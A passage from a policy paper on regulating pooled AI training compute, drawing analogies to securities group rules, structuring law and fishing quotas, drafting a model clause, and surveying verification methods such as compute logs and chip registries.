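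The SEC has tried to settle whether holders must have an agreement to count as a group. Its older rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), applies to persons who "agree to act together", while the statute requires only that they act as a group. In 2022 the SEC proposed to align the rule with the statute, so that holders could not avoid being treated as a group by pointing to the lack of an agreement. It did not adopt that change in the final rules, SEC (2023), but issued guidance on how the existing law applies to groups, which the law firm Gunderson Dettmer describes in *SEC Accelerates Beneficial Ownership Reporting on Schedules 13D and 13G*.

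Under that guidance, concerted action or an informal understanding can be enough to form a group. Shareholders do not form one merely by exchanging views or meeting a company's managers together. But an investor who privately tells others that it is about to disclose a large stake, so that they will buy before the price rises, may form a group with those who do buy. This is a sensible attempt to separate conversation from coordination, but courts still have to decide each case on its facts.

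The known weakness is the "wolf pack", in which several funds buy into a company at about the same time, each expecting the others to support a campaign but none promising to. The remedies are also mild. Courts can order investors to correct their disclosures, and the SEC can seek fines, but judges rarely take away votes. The trial judge in the CSX case let the funds vote their shares, and they won seats on the railway's board long before the appeals court ruled in 2011.

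### Splitting as an offence in itself

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and must add together transactions made in one business day if they know the same person is behind them. A customer can avoid a report by spreading transactions over several days or banks, so Congress made structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a report, a crime.

The offence depends on the customer's reason for splitting the money. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* prohibits causing or trying to cause a bank to omit a report "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Treasury regulations define structuring to cover one person or several working together, at any number of banks, on any number of days and with any amount of cash.

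The rule therefore does not need an ownership test or a list of connected persons. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop earns commits no offence. If she has $27,000 in the safe and deposits it over three days to avoid a report, she commits one, even if she earned the money honestly. A friend who knowingly makes one of the deposits for her can be guilty too.

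The most important case on structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid a reporting requirement, is *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack and tried to pay a large part of it in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went to several banks and bought cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the statute then punished only wilful violations, and prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal.

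Congress removed that requirement for structuring the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove that a defendant knew about the reporting rule and split the cash to avoid it, but not that the defendant knew doing so was a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It rises to ten if the person was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

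A rule that depends on purpose has two weaknesses. Purpose is hard to prove, because a series of $9,500 deposits looks suspicious but may have an innocent explanation. The rule can also punish people who have done no harm beyond avoiding a form. The government can seize structured money, and for years tax investigators seized cash that small businesses had earned lawfully. After press reports about these cases, the Internal Revenue Service announced in 2014 that it would generally stop, and Congress limited such seizures by law in 2019.

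### Fishing quotas

Many American fisheries have a fixed total catch, which regulators divide into shares that owners can sell or lease. Fisheries are the closest of the four fields to a scheme of tradable compute allowances. Federal law requires fishery managers to prevent anyone from acquiring an excessive share, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) enforces the caps on shares.

In the Pacific trawl fishery for groundfish, which live near the sea floor, the caps vary by species. One person may hold up to 2.6% of the quota for Dover sole and 17.7% for cowcod in the southern area, but no more than 2.7% of the combined quota for all groundfish other than whiting. Under eCFR's *Shorebased IFQ Program* (IFQ stands for individual fishing quota), a person's total includes a proportional share of the quota held by any business in which they have a financial interest. Someone who owns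 a fifth of a company with 2% of a species' quota adds 0.4% to their total.

Control counts separately from ownership and is defined very broadly. The definition covers anyone who can direct the business that holds the quota, replace its managers, block a sale of the quota or restrict its use through loan terms. A final general clause covers anyone with a controlling influence "through any means whatsoever". A person who owns none of a company but can decide where and when it uses its quota would be over the cap if the company held too much.

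Banks that hold quota only as security for loans are exempt unless fishing businesses control them. Lenders that are not chartered banks must apply for this exemption every year and name every shareholder with 2% or more. Applicants for a quota permit must also list anyone with an interest of 2% or more.

Anyone over the cap has 90 days to sell the excess. After that, NMFS revokes any unsold excess without compensation and distributes it among the other holders. Owners who already held too much when the scheme began had until 30 November 2015 to sell, according to a later NMFS rule.

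Other fisheries attribute ownership differently. Each pollock company in Alaska may harvest no more than 17.5% of the directed fishery, and its total includes all the pollock of any company in which it owns or controls at least 10%. NMFS notes that the Pacific type of rule lets a person hold more quota than this 10% rule does. NMFS (2017) moved community groups in western Alaska to proportional counting to match a change in the statute. In New England, anyone who owns any part of a permit counts as the owner of all of it.

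| Fishery | Part of a company's quota that counts against a 5% owner | Part that counts against a 20% owner |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific trawl | 5% | 20% |
| Alaska pollock | None | All |
| New England groundfish | All | All |

These figures assume that the owner does not control the company. New England's method appears the strictest, but its caps are generous. Under NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions* (2017), nobody may hold more than 5% of the permits or an average of more than 15.5% of the catch across the 15 groundfish stocks, or 232.5 percentage points in total. In February 2017 the largest owner had 50 permits, against a limit of 67, and no owner had more than 141 points.

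Because the cap on catch is an average across stocks, an owner can hold far more than 15.5% of one stock. One commenter described an owner with 50% of one stock and 30% of two others who would still be well within the limit. In NMFS's worst case, one owner would hold 73% of the winter flounder on Georges Bank. NMFS considered this unrealistic because a buyer would have to find and afford exactly the right permits, and because buyers in its simulations usually ended up with less than 20% of any stock.

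### Lawful pools of fishing quota

Most New England groundfish boats belong to sectors, associations whose members lawfully combine their shares. Each permit carries a percentage of the catch. NMFS adds up the percentages of a sector's members and gives the sector a single annual allocation, which the sector divides among them. Twenty owners with 2% of a stock each can therefore form a sector with 40% of it, though no single owner could normally acquire that much.

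The caps apply to each member but not to the sector's combined allocation. A commenter asked NMFS to cap sectors as well, and it refused for two reasons. First, sectors had always given each member a catch in proportion to what that member contributed, so they did not control how anyone fished. NMFS said it might reconsider if sectors began to do so. Second, no rule prevented a sector close to a cap from splitting into two sectors that kept cooperating.

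The two reasons are not equally strong. If members keep their own fish, a sector is more like a shared account than a single large owner, and there is little danger of the market power that the caps address. The ease of splitting shows that a cap on associations would fail unless NMFS also had a test for two associations that act together, like the one for commodity traders, but it is not really an argument that sectors are harmless.

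NMFS was stricter about transfers between relatives. An owner who buys a permit that takes them above the 232.5 points may keep it, but must leave at least one permit unused and cannot buy more. The original plan did not restrict who could buy the excess permits, so an owner could have sold them to a family member and kept control of them. NMFS added a requirement that such sales be at arm's length, meaning between independent and unrelated parties. Two commenters objected that the regional fishery council should have discussed this first.

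A sector's greatest weakness is probably that it depends on its members to report honestly. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest groundfish fleets in New England, pleaded guilty in 2017 to falsely reporting nearly 800,000 pounds of fish. His boats belonged to a sector that was responsible for monitoring its members' catch. Later that year NMFS withdrew the sector's permission to operate. Its members could combine their quotas, but their catch totals were unreliable because the dominant member had falsified some of the figures.

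### Comparing the elements

The table compares five elements of these rules. In American courts, "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in civil cases, and "beyond reasonable doubt" is the much higher standard in criminal cases.

| Model | Trigger | Attribution test | Standard of proof | Main exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity limits | More contracts than the limit | 10% ownership, control, agreement or identical strategies | More likely than not; firms must justify their own exemptions | Independent trading, passive fund investors | Fines and court orders |
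| Section 13(d) | More than 5% of a class of shares | Acting as a group | More likely than not, often from indirect evidence | Lenders, some purchases open to all holders | Corrected disclosure and fines; rarely loss of votes |
| Structuring | Cash report above $10,000 | None; the offence depends on purpose | Beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases | None needed for ordinary small deposits | Up to 5 years in prison, or 10 in serious cases |
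| Pacific fishing quotas | Cap for each species and for the total | Proportional ownership, or control by any means | Ownership forms and an official decision, open to appeal | Banks | Forced sale, then loss of the excess |
| New England groundfish | 5% of permits or an average of 15.5% of the catch | Any part-ownership counts in full | Owners' own declarations on permit forms | A sector's combined catch; holdings from before the rule | No further purchases; excess permits stay unused |

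Commodity limits and section 13(d) cover agreements between independent parties, including unwritten ones. The Pacific rule covers a contract only if it gives one party control over another's quota. New England's caps apply only to ownership, so joining a sector by contract doesn't change a member's individual total. The structuring offence can apply to any kind of arrangement, but only if people made it to avoid a report, so partners who combined their money for an ordinary business reason would not commit it.

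Suppose twenty companies each own 5% of a joint venture and none of them controls it. Because the stakes are so small, the Alaskan rule counts none of the venture's holdings against the owners, and neither would the commodity rule's ownership test on its own. The Pacific rule counts a twentieth of the venture's quota toward each owner's cap and all of it toward the venture's own cap. New England's rule counts all of the venture's holdings against every owner. The commodity rule does the same if the owners act under an agreement, because it then treats their twenty stakes as one.

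Ownership tests are the easiest to apply, because officials can take most of the information from forms that holders must file anyway. Agreement tests cover many more arrangements but can require long investigations. In the CSX case, the dispute over whether two funds had acted as a group was still in court three years after the shareholder vote it concerned.

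## Writing a rule for compute pools

A rule for compute pools needs a test based on agreement, because independent partners have no common owner. The rule can leave officials with less to investigate by requiring partners to declare themselves before they start. Drafters must also define what the partners have in common, which is harder for a model than for a soybean contract or a company share. Two firms that train at separate sites and exchange results every half hour could count as training one model or two, depending on the rule's wording.

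### A model clause

A first draft might read:

1. Two or more holders form a pool when they use compute to train the same model under an agreement or understanding, whether or not they have written it down.
2. Holders train the same model when results from one holder's training change the parameters that another is training, or when one holder continues from parameters that another supplied.
3. The pool's total includes every operation that anyone performs to train the model, to train any model it starts from, and to produce data made for it. Each operation counts once.
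4. Holders under common control count as one holder. A company that holders set up together has only the allowance they transfer to it.
5. A pool may not train a model if its total would exceed [limit].
6. At least 60 days before joint training begins, the partners appoint a lead partner. The lead partner gives the regulator the names of the partners, the sites, the planned total and the names of everyone who will receive the model, and reports any change before it takes effect.
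7. The lead partner is liable for the whole excess over the limit. So is any other partner who knew, or should have known, that the pool was exceeding it. A partner who could not have known is liable only for its own contribution.

Drafters set the policy on pools when they choose the limit, which could be zero, one allowance, a figure in a licence or a fixed number of FLOP.

The definition of "same model" combines two tests because no simple test covers every arrangement. The table compares three candidates and leaves out the agreement requirement for now.

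| Test for "same model" | Sites average full copies | Each site holds part of the model | Relay | Strangers adapt one published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights: holders train copies of the same parameters at the same time | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered by mistake |
| Shared updates: results from one holder's training change another's parameters during training | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
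| Shared history: one holder continues from parameters that another produced | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered by mistake |

Checking whether participants hold the same weights is the most obvious test for pooling, and the weakest. In the Pluralis-8B run, no participant ever had the whole model, and Avraham and colleagues present this as a way to build models that contributors train and own collectively. A rule that looked for matching copies would miss such a run at any size. The draft clause uses shared updates and shared history together, and excludes strangers by requiring an agreement.

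Counting each operation once matters when partners train separate copies of a model and then merge them. Suppose one holder trains a model with 4×10^24 FLOP. Three partners each take a copy and train it with another 10^24 FLOP, then they average the three results. The merged model took 7×10^24 FLOP in total. An official who added up the compute used to train each copy would count the original training three times and get 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which is over the reference case's danger line of 10^25.

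Partners with different chips also need a common unit of compute. Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation then counts as about two and an 8-bit operation still counts as one, so partners can't lower their total by using arithmetic less precise than 16-bit.

Drafters could define the agreement more narrowly or more broadly. A rule that required a written agreement would be easy to apply but also easy to avoid. A rule limited to agreements made "for the purpose of exceeding an allowance", wording borrowed from the law on structuring, would miss partners who pooled for honest reasons, although their model would be just as large. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't require an agreement. This leaves the least to prove, but it also catches owners who share chips without planning a joint model.

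The wording on liability is a compromise. If each of twenty equal partners were liable only for its own contribution, a breach would cost each a twentieth of the penalty, and pools might treat that as a fee. If each were liable for the whole penalty, a small university could owe a national laboratory's fine. Jurisdiction is another reason to have a lead partner. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state promises not to permit prohibited runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. If a pool's partners are in five countries and none exceeds the limit alone, each government could say it had permitted nothing unlawful.

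Open networks may have nobody to appoint as lead partner. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised run would have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". For the networks that exist today, the clause could name a default lead partner, such as whoever runs the program that selects contributors' updates. That default would not work for a network with no such program.

### Six test cases

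In a joint venture, three holders might each transfer 4×10^24 FLOP of allowance to a new company, which trains one model with 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The draft rule doesn't cover this, because the company is a single holder using its own allowance. Drafters could add that a holder who uses allowances transferred by others forms a pool with them, so their combined compute would exceed the danger line. If the same company trained two unrelated models with 6×10^24 FLOP each, neither would exceed the line, because the clause adds up compute by model, not by owner.

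As an unwanted side effect, the addition would make anyone who sold an allowance a partner in whatever the buyer trained, with a partner's duties. Drafters could restrict the addition to sellers who own part of the buyer or receive its model, but then a rich firm could buy allowances for cash and train as large a model as it liked.

Two firms might take turns training one model. The first uses 5×10^24 FLOP and the second adds 4×10^24. In the next period the first firm adds another 2×10^24, which brings the total to 1.1×10^25. Under the clause, all three turns count toward the total, regardless of when they happened.

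The rule also covers a hospital group that buys a model and spends 10^21 FLOP adapting it to medical records, because the hospital group continues training from parameters the developer supplied under contract. An exemption for small additions would solve this. The limit could be 10^23 FLOP, which is Scher and colleagues' ceiling on post-training and 2% of one allowance. Officials would have to add up the exempt training along each model's line of descent. Otherwise, fifty cooperating buyers could each train the model in turn and together add a full allowance. Officials would not count together the training done by thousands of customers who adapt separate copies and never merge them.

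**A customer renting from several clouds.** The outcome depends on whose allowance the rented FLOP count against. If they count against the customer's, there is no pool, and that allowance already limits the run. If they count against the cloud companies', three companies could each rent the customer 4×10^24 FLOP without knowing about the others. The companies would have contracts with the customer but no understanding with each other, so the draft does not cover the run.

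Holding the customer liable is simpler than treating its cloud companies as a pool, which would make each company liable for its competitors' sales. The rule would also require cloud companies to ask what the customer is training and whose allowance it is using. A cloud company would be liable only if it knew the answer was false.

**A university consortium.** Research groups often get time on public supercomputers in allotments too small to train a language model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes how researchers trained a single model with 0.6 billion parameters across LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. The machines had different hardware, separate job queues and no shared network or file system.

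Training such a model on 20 tokens of text per parameter takes about 4×10^19 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of one allowance. Under the draft, the universities would still have to appoint a lead partner, wait 60 days and accept liability. A minimum size for notification would remove most of this burden. Scher and colleagues require no report below 10^22 FLOP, which is more than 200 times the consortium's total.

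Larger consortia would need flexible notification, because time on each machine expires on its own schedule and sites join and leave during the run. The lead partner could list possible sites in advance. Similarly, in Scher and colleagues' draft, officials approve a set of small changes to the training procedure before a run starts.

The law also has to specify which university body holds the allowance. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, quotes one developer as saying that "every professor or every AI institute has a quota". If legal allowances followed these internal quotas, two professors in one department would form a pool whenever they trained a model together.

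If a developer publishes a model's parameters and a stranger trains the model further, the rule should not treat them as a pool, because they have never communicated. But most published models come with a licence, which is a contract, so a court could find an agreement between the developer and everyone who downloads the model. The rule should therefore state that a licence offered to everyone on the same terms does not create a pool.

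That exception leaves a gap. Three holders could take turns improving a model, each publishing it for the next, and reach 1.5×10^25 FLOP without communicating privately. Officials would need signs of coordination, such as technical help, advance notice of the release, or a second holder that had kept its allowance free to take over. American guidance on shareholder groups treats private tip-offs as a sign of coordination in much the same way. If holders coordinated only through publication, the clause would not apply, and the regulator would need a limit on each model's total history, which would also stop the stranger the exception protects.

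**States that merge their quotas by treaty.** A public treaty is the easiest agreement to prove. If twenty states each contribute 5×10^24 FLOP to one model, the clause plainly applies. It is harder to decide what counts as one state. The European Union could join the regime as a single party with one allowance, or its 27 members could join separately with 1.35×10^26 FLOP in total. Under a clause that banned pools, the choice between these two forms of membership would change the EU's compute allowance by a factor of 27.

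Fines also work badly between governments. A penalty the regulator can impose without a court, such as a smaller allowance in the next period, is more likely to work, although a state could respond by leaving the regime.

### Why a regulator might want pools

Few countries could train a leading model alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) studies twenty places, including France and Canada, whose best-known developers are Mistral and Cohere. According to published estimates, no local developer in any of the twenty had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by the end of July 2026.

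Cost is a large part of the reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that the cluster for a frontier run costs about ten times as much as the run itself, and notes that every frontier AI company had already formed a compute partnership with a large technology company. Public bodies that want to pool compute are therefore asking for what the leading companies have arranged commercially.

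Some public projects manage without partners. Researchers in Switzerland trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on a single national supercomputer. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls this a first for academia at that size. Other projects are collaborations, such as OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 European institutions are developing open models (*If open source is to win, it must go public*, 2025). The Apertus team and institutions from India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates plan to pool compute, data and researchers to build another open model, according to AI Productivity's trade report *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*.

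Proposals for governments go further. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* recommends one European hub for researchers and one to five for compute, open to like-minded countries outside the EU. The think tank estimates that the investment is too large for any single European actor. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan compare their proposed international public-private laboratory to Airbus, which European governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing.

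These plans pool money, chips and staff rather than allowances, which don't exist yet. Under an allowance scheme, they could run out of permitted FLOP long before they reached the limits of their hardware. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has about 24,000 AI chips. If each matches an H100 and runs at 40% of its peak speed, Jupiter would use up one reference-case allowance in six days.

The other argument for pools is supervision. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that one international project may be easier to keep safe and secure than many separate ones, if each extra developer adds large risks. Worried members could halt the project before its next stage. The researchers also say the argument may not hold, because developers working in parallel may find more safety methods.

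They also point out that the more a country invests in a joint project, the less likely it is to be hiding another of similar size. Allowances make this more exact, because a holder that contributes 4.5×10^24 FLOP to a pool has only 5×10^23 left for its own model, a tenth of what it could otherwise use. This works only for declared chips, and only if partners contribute most of their allowances. If twenty holders each gave a quarter of their allowances and spent the rest alone, the regulator would have 21 models to supervise instead of 20.

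*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rates federated consortia as strong on monitoring because members' contributions are explicit and auditable. Members' real power depends on whether they help set the training objective or merely accept a coordinator's.

### The case against, and whom a ban would protect

A successful pool produces a more capable model, and in a joint run every partner can leave with a copy. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a single international project could help an oppressive government monopolise the technology. They add that there is no agreement on how to govern such a project. Even modest cooperation is slow. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in June 2026, after initial opposition from France. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites this as evidence of European fragmentation.

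These are good reasons to control pools, but a ban without exemptions would favour whoever is already ahead. Suppose a regulator based allowances on existing chips, so that one company received 5×10^25 FLOP and twenty others 5×10^24 each. The largest company could use its whole allowance on one model, at as many of its own sites as it liked. Ten of the others would have to pool their allowances to match it, which the ban would forbid. They could still merge into one company, so the ban would also encourage mergers.

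Equal allowances would remove that advantage but not the advantage of starting earlier. Companies that had trained models with close to 10^27 FLOP before the rule began would keep them, while newcomers could use only a two-hundredth as much compute. Better algorithms would narrow the gap over time, for the leading companies as well as for everyone else. Sastry and colleagues expect a quota on chip production to raise the price of compute, which would further disadvantage those who already struggle to afford it.

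The strength of this argument depends on the purpose of the limit. If 10^25 FLOP were enough to make a catastrophe likely, a pool of poor countries that used more than that would be as dangerous as a rich company, and fairness would be a reason to lower the company's allowance. If the allowances exist to slow development or spread it more evenly, banning pools defeats part of their purpose.

### Four policies

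Each policy corresponds to a different limit in the model clause. The last column assumes that distributing training across twenty sites wastes half the compute.

| Policy | Limit on a pool's total | Largest joint model for the twenty holders | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban pools | Zero | None | None |
| Count the pool as one holder | One allowance | 5×10^24 FLOP | 2.5×10^24 FLOP |
| License pools case by case | Set in each licence | Up to 10^26 FLOP | Up to 5×10^25 FLOP |
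| Allow pools up to a set size, here 10^25 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5×10^24 FLOP |

A ban is the simplest policy to state, but it needs the same definition of a pool as the others. Without a minimum size, it would make the three-supercomputer university run illegal.

If the pool counts as one holder, pooling doesn't permit a larger training run. Each of the twenty could contribute 2.5×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of its allowance, and use the rest alone. The policy still helps holders who lack chips or money, but not those who already use their full allowances. Ten small states that can each supply only a tenth of an allowance could together train the largest model the rule permits.

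A stricter version of the rule would count the pool's total compute against every partner's allowance, much as New England's fishing rules count a whole permit against each part-owner. One run of 5×10^24 FLOP would then use up all twenty allowances. The result would be one supervised model instead of 21, but few holders would accept this rule unless the joint model were much larger.

Licensing fits public projects best, because the regulator can attach conditions. It could require all the chips to be at one site, or let partners use the finished model through an online interface instead of receiving copies. Sastry and colleagues consider such an interface for an international project and say that transferring the parameters securely to members would be extremely difficult.

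If pools needed approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, as larger runs do under Scher and colleagues' draft, either of the two leading AI powers could block a joint project by everyone else. The draft also lets the head of its technical body approve exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but either country can veto them. To guard against such vetoes, a licensing body would need published criteria, a deadline and members from countries without large AI companies.

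A fixed size limit lets partners know their pool is allowed without applying for approval. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, two holders could contribute all their compute, or all twenty could contribute a tenth of theirs. After losses, the pool of twenty would get a model about as good as one holder could train alone, while the scaling-law estimate suggests a pool of two would keep roughly 85% of its compute. The rule would therefore favour small pools, and the twenty holders could form ten of them, each with a model at the danger line. Drafters should state the limit in FLOP rather than as a number of partners, because two large holders can matter more than twenty small ones.

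A rule could also combine these policies by allowing pools up to a set size, requiring notification above a smaller minimum, and licensing larger public projects. This would answer most of the objections to a ban, but it would require more staff than any of the policies alone, and the licensing body would face strong political pressure over the largest projects.

### A ceiling on any single run

The simplest alternative is to limit the total compute used on one model, regardless of who contributes it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a limit. The two with the highest limit, 10^27 FLOP, also require licences or monitoring from 10^25. Under these proposals, a pool that crossed the danger line in the reference case would be legal but supervised.

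A ceiling applies regardless of agreements or ownership, so officials would not need to prove that two firms had an understanding. But they would still need the model clause's rules on what counts as the same model and which operations count toward its total. Without them, a relay would escape the ceiling.

Pooling would still be useful under a ceiling. If the limit were 10^25, any two holders could reach it together. Reaching a limit of 10^27 would take 200 full allowances, so it would not constrain the twenty holders. Partners could also train many separate models up to the ceiling, each specialised in a different task, or divide up the small experiments that lead to better training methods. Distillation would also let them get round the ceiling unless drafters counted the teacher models' compute towards the student's total.

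## Finding out that several holders are training one model

A ceiling on a single run, like every other rule for pools, works only if officials can tell which operations went into the same model. An auditor who checks one holder sees only that holder's part of the run, which is lawful. In the reference case, three auditors could each visit one of the three partners and correctly report that it had used exactly 5×10^24 FLOP, while the partners together trained a model with 1.5×10^25 FLOP. Checking each partner more carefully would not help, because the reports would already be accurate.

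Proposals for AI audits usually focus on individual companies. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside experts to assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. Such an auditor learns a great deal about one company but usually owes it confidentiality, and so can't compare its records with a rival's. To find a pool, an official body must be able to see the records of several holders at once.

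### Declared and undeclared pools

A declared pool leaves evidence that officials can cross-check: the partners' agreement, their notice to the regulator of who leads the project, their payments to each other for chips, electricity or staff time, and the shared model. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.5×10^25 FLOP. If the partners' records add up to only 10^25, either a partner has left out some compute or the pool has an undeclared member. This test depends on an honest count of tokens and misses any compute spent on synthetic data.

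Partners in an undeclared pool may have the same contracts and payments as declared partners, but the regulator does not receive records of them and does not know whom to ask, so it has to compare the routine records of all holders. It would have reason to ask questions if two holders trained models of the same size and design in the same weeks, if one started from parameters identical to those another had just saved, or if money or engineers moved between two supposedly separate projects.

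These patterns can have innocent explanations. Two universities that adapt the same published model start from identical parameters, and developers often copy a successful design. Officials can therefore compare records to decide which holders to investigate, but a match does not prove that the holders agreed to work together.

Software can quickly compare every pair of holders if everyone keeps records in the same form, since 200 holders form only 19,900 pairs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that unclear counting methods create loopholes, and proposes principles for a standard that works consistently across companies and jurisdictions. Without such a standard, one country might count discarded experiments while another did not, and officials could mistake the difference in bookkeeping for a missing contribution.

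### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, set out a general scheme for overseeing large-scale AI computing. They divide the task into four checks:

1. The holder really did the training or other work that it declared.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The holder's known data centres did no other large job.
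4. The holder has no undeclared data centre or large, scattered collection of chips.

Three partners who each declared their own training accurately could pass all four checks, because each check looks at one holder at a time. Baker and colleagues count scattered chips as a single cluster only if one body controls them, so independent partners' chips count as separate clusters. They also designed the scheme for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A holder in the reference case, with about a thousand H100s running for 58 days, falls below that scale, while all twenty holders together are well above it. To regulate pools, a regulator needs a fifth check on whether several holders' declarations describe the same model.

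Baker and colleagues recognise that violations too small to notice can add up, for example when a holder hides some compute in a declared data centre and some in an undeclared one. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. That works for two parts, but a pool can have many more. The allowances in the reference case are already half the danger line, and three holders together still cross it. To keep all twenty from crossing it, the allowances would have to shrink to 5×10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their present size.

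Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. The table applies them to pools.

| Layer | What it could show about a pool | What it lacks today |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each site used | Secure enough chips; holders might have to replace old ones |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Whether a site did only the job it declared | Vetted devices and small secure clusters to analyse the data |
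| Sensors such as power meters, with partial re-running of the training | Whether declared jobs account for all the compute | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | That an agreement exists, and who joined it | Legal protection and rewards, but no new technology |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between the partners' accounts | A right to question staff at every partner |
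| National intelligence | Contacts, purchases and plans | Evidence that other countries can check for themselves |

Commentators disagree about whether this is enough to start. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could read records, question staff and examine hardware would make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. But Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist.

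Baker and colleagues give each side some support. They think the layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation, though how well these would work is unclear. They expect violators could get round the layers that rely on devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. AI Frontiers is also writing about runs that nobody approved. But partners in a pool may each have approval for their own run, so an inspector has to recognise that it is part of a larger one.

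### Verified compute logs

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, wants to slow AI development and says he has medium confidence in the argument. Auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is divided as claimed, and that the company uses no other compute, such as a partner's chips, which its own auditor cannot see.

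*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how such a log could work. Each job's entry gives the number of GPU-hours it used, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. For research jobs, including training, the entry also gives the owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. The company converts the GPU-hours into H100-equivalents, sorts the jobs into categories and estimates how much compute stood idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not improve its models' capabilities. An auditor then verifies the report.

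Regulators would have to adapt this log to find pools, because its entries for research jobs do not name the model. They could require a fingerprint of the starting parameters, which is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files give the same code, and the code does not reveal their contents. In a joint run that averages full copies, all sites start each round with the same parameters, so their fingerprints would match. In a relay, each holder's first fingerprint would match the previous holder's last. Comparing fingerprints would not detect a run in which each site holds a different part of the model, so the log should also name every other holder that supplied or received results.

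A log of GPU-hours gives only an upper limit on the FLOP used, unless it also records how fast the chips ran. Using up one allowance takes about 1.4 million H100-hours at peak speed, but 3.5 million at 40% of peak.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to manipulate it. They estimate that the additional measures they propose would let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure of this kind. If a 6% error applied to a holder's whole allowance in the reference case, 3×10^23 FLOP could be missing from the log. Across all twenty holders, the missing compute could reach 6×10^24 FLOP, which is more than one allowance but below the danger line. For a company that used 10^27 FLOP, it could reach 6×10^25, six times the line.

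Three partners can together exceed the compute threshold even if all their logs are accurate. Dean and Larsen count external compute among the weaknesses that worry them most, because it can distort a report without anyone deliberately lying, and they recommend that companies state that they do not use it. A regulator could require a similar statement that no other holder's compute went into the model. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal liability. If they did, the person who signed the statement could be held liable for an undeclared partner.

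Holders will hesitate to hand over logs that reveal their code, data and plans, especially if a rival government can read them. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on arms control and AI, argues that every gain in assurance may also expose strategically valuable information. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could reduce this problem. It lets several parties encrypt their data and give access only to a program that all of them have examined. If two holders were suspected of training the same model, the program could compare their models and report only whether they matched. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with the AI company Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break present versions.

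The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a verification system that does not rely on the chips' own security. Devices would read the network traffic at a data centre, and a separate test environment would produce a report in a format that both sides had agreed on in advance. Repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring would guard against cheating by either side. A shared environment of this kind could also compare several holders' records, but somebody would have to build and install the equipment at each site.

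### Registries and location checks

A chip registry lists who owns each AI chip and records when chips change owners or go out of service. Under an allowance scheme, officials can use it to calculate how many GPU-hours a holder has available and compare that total with the log. A thousand H100s provide 8.76 million GPU-hours a year, and a holder whose chips run at 40% of peak needs 3.5 million of them to use up its allowance. The other 60% must appear in the log as something else, such as work for customers or idle time, so auditors have to check the idle hours as carefully as the working ones.

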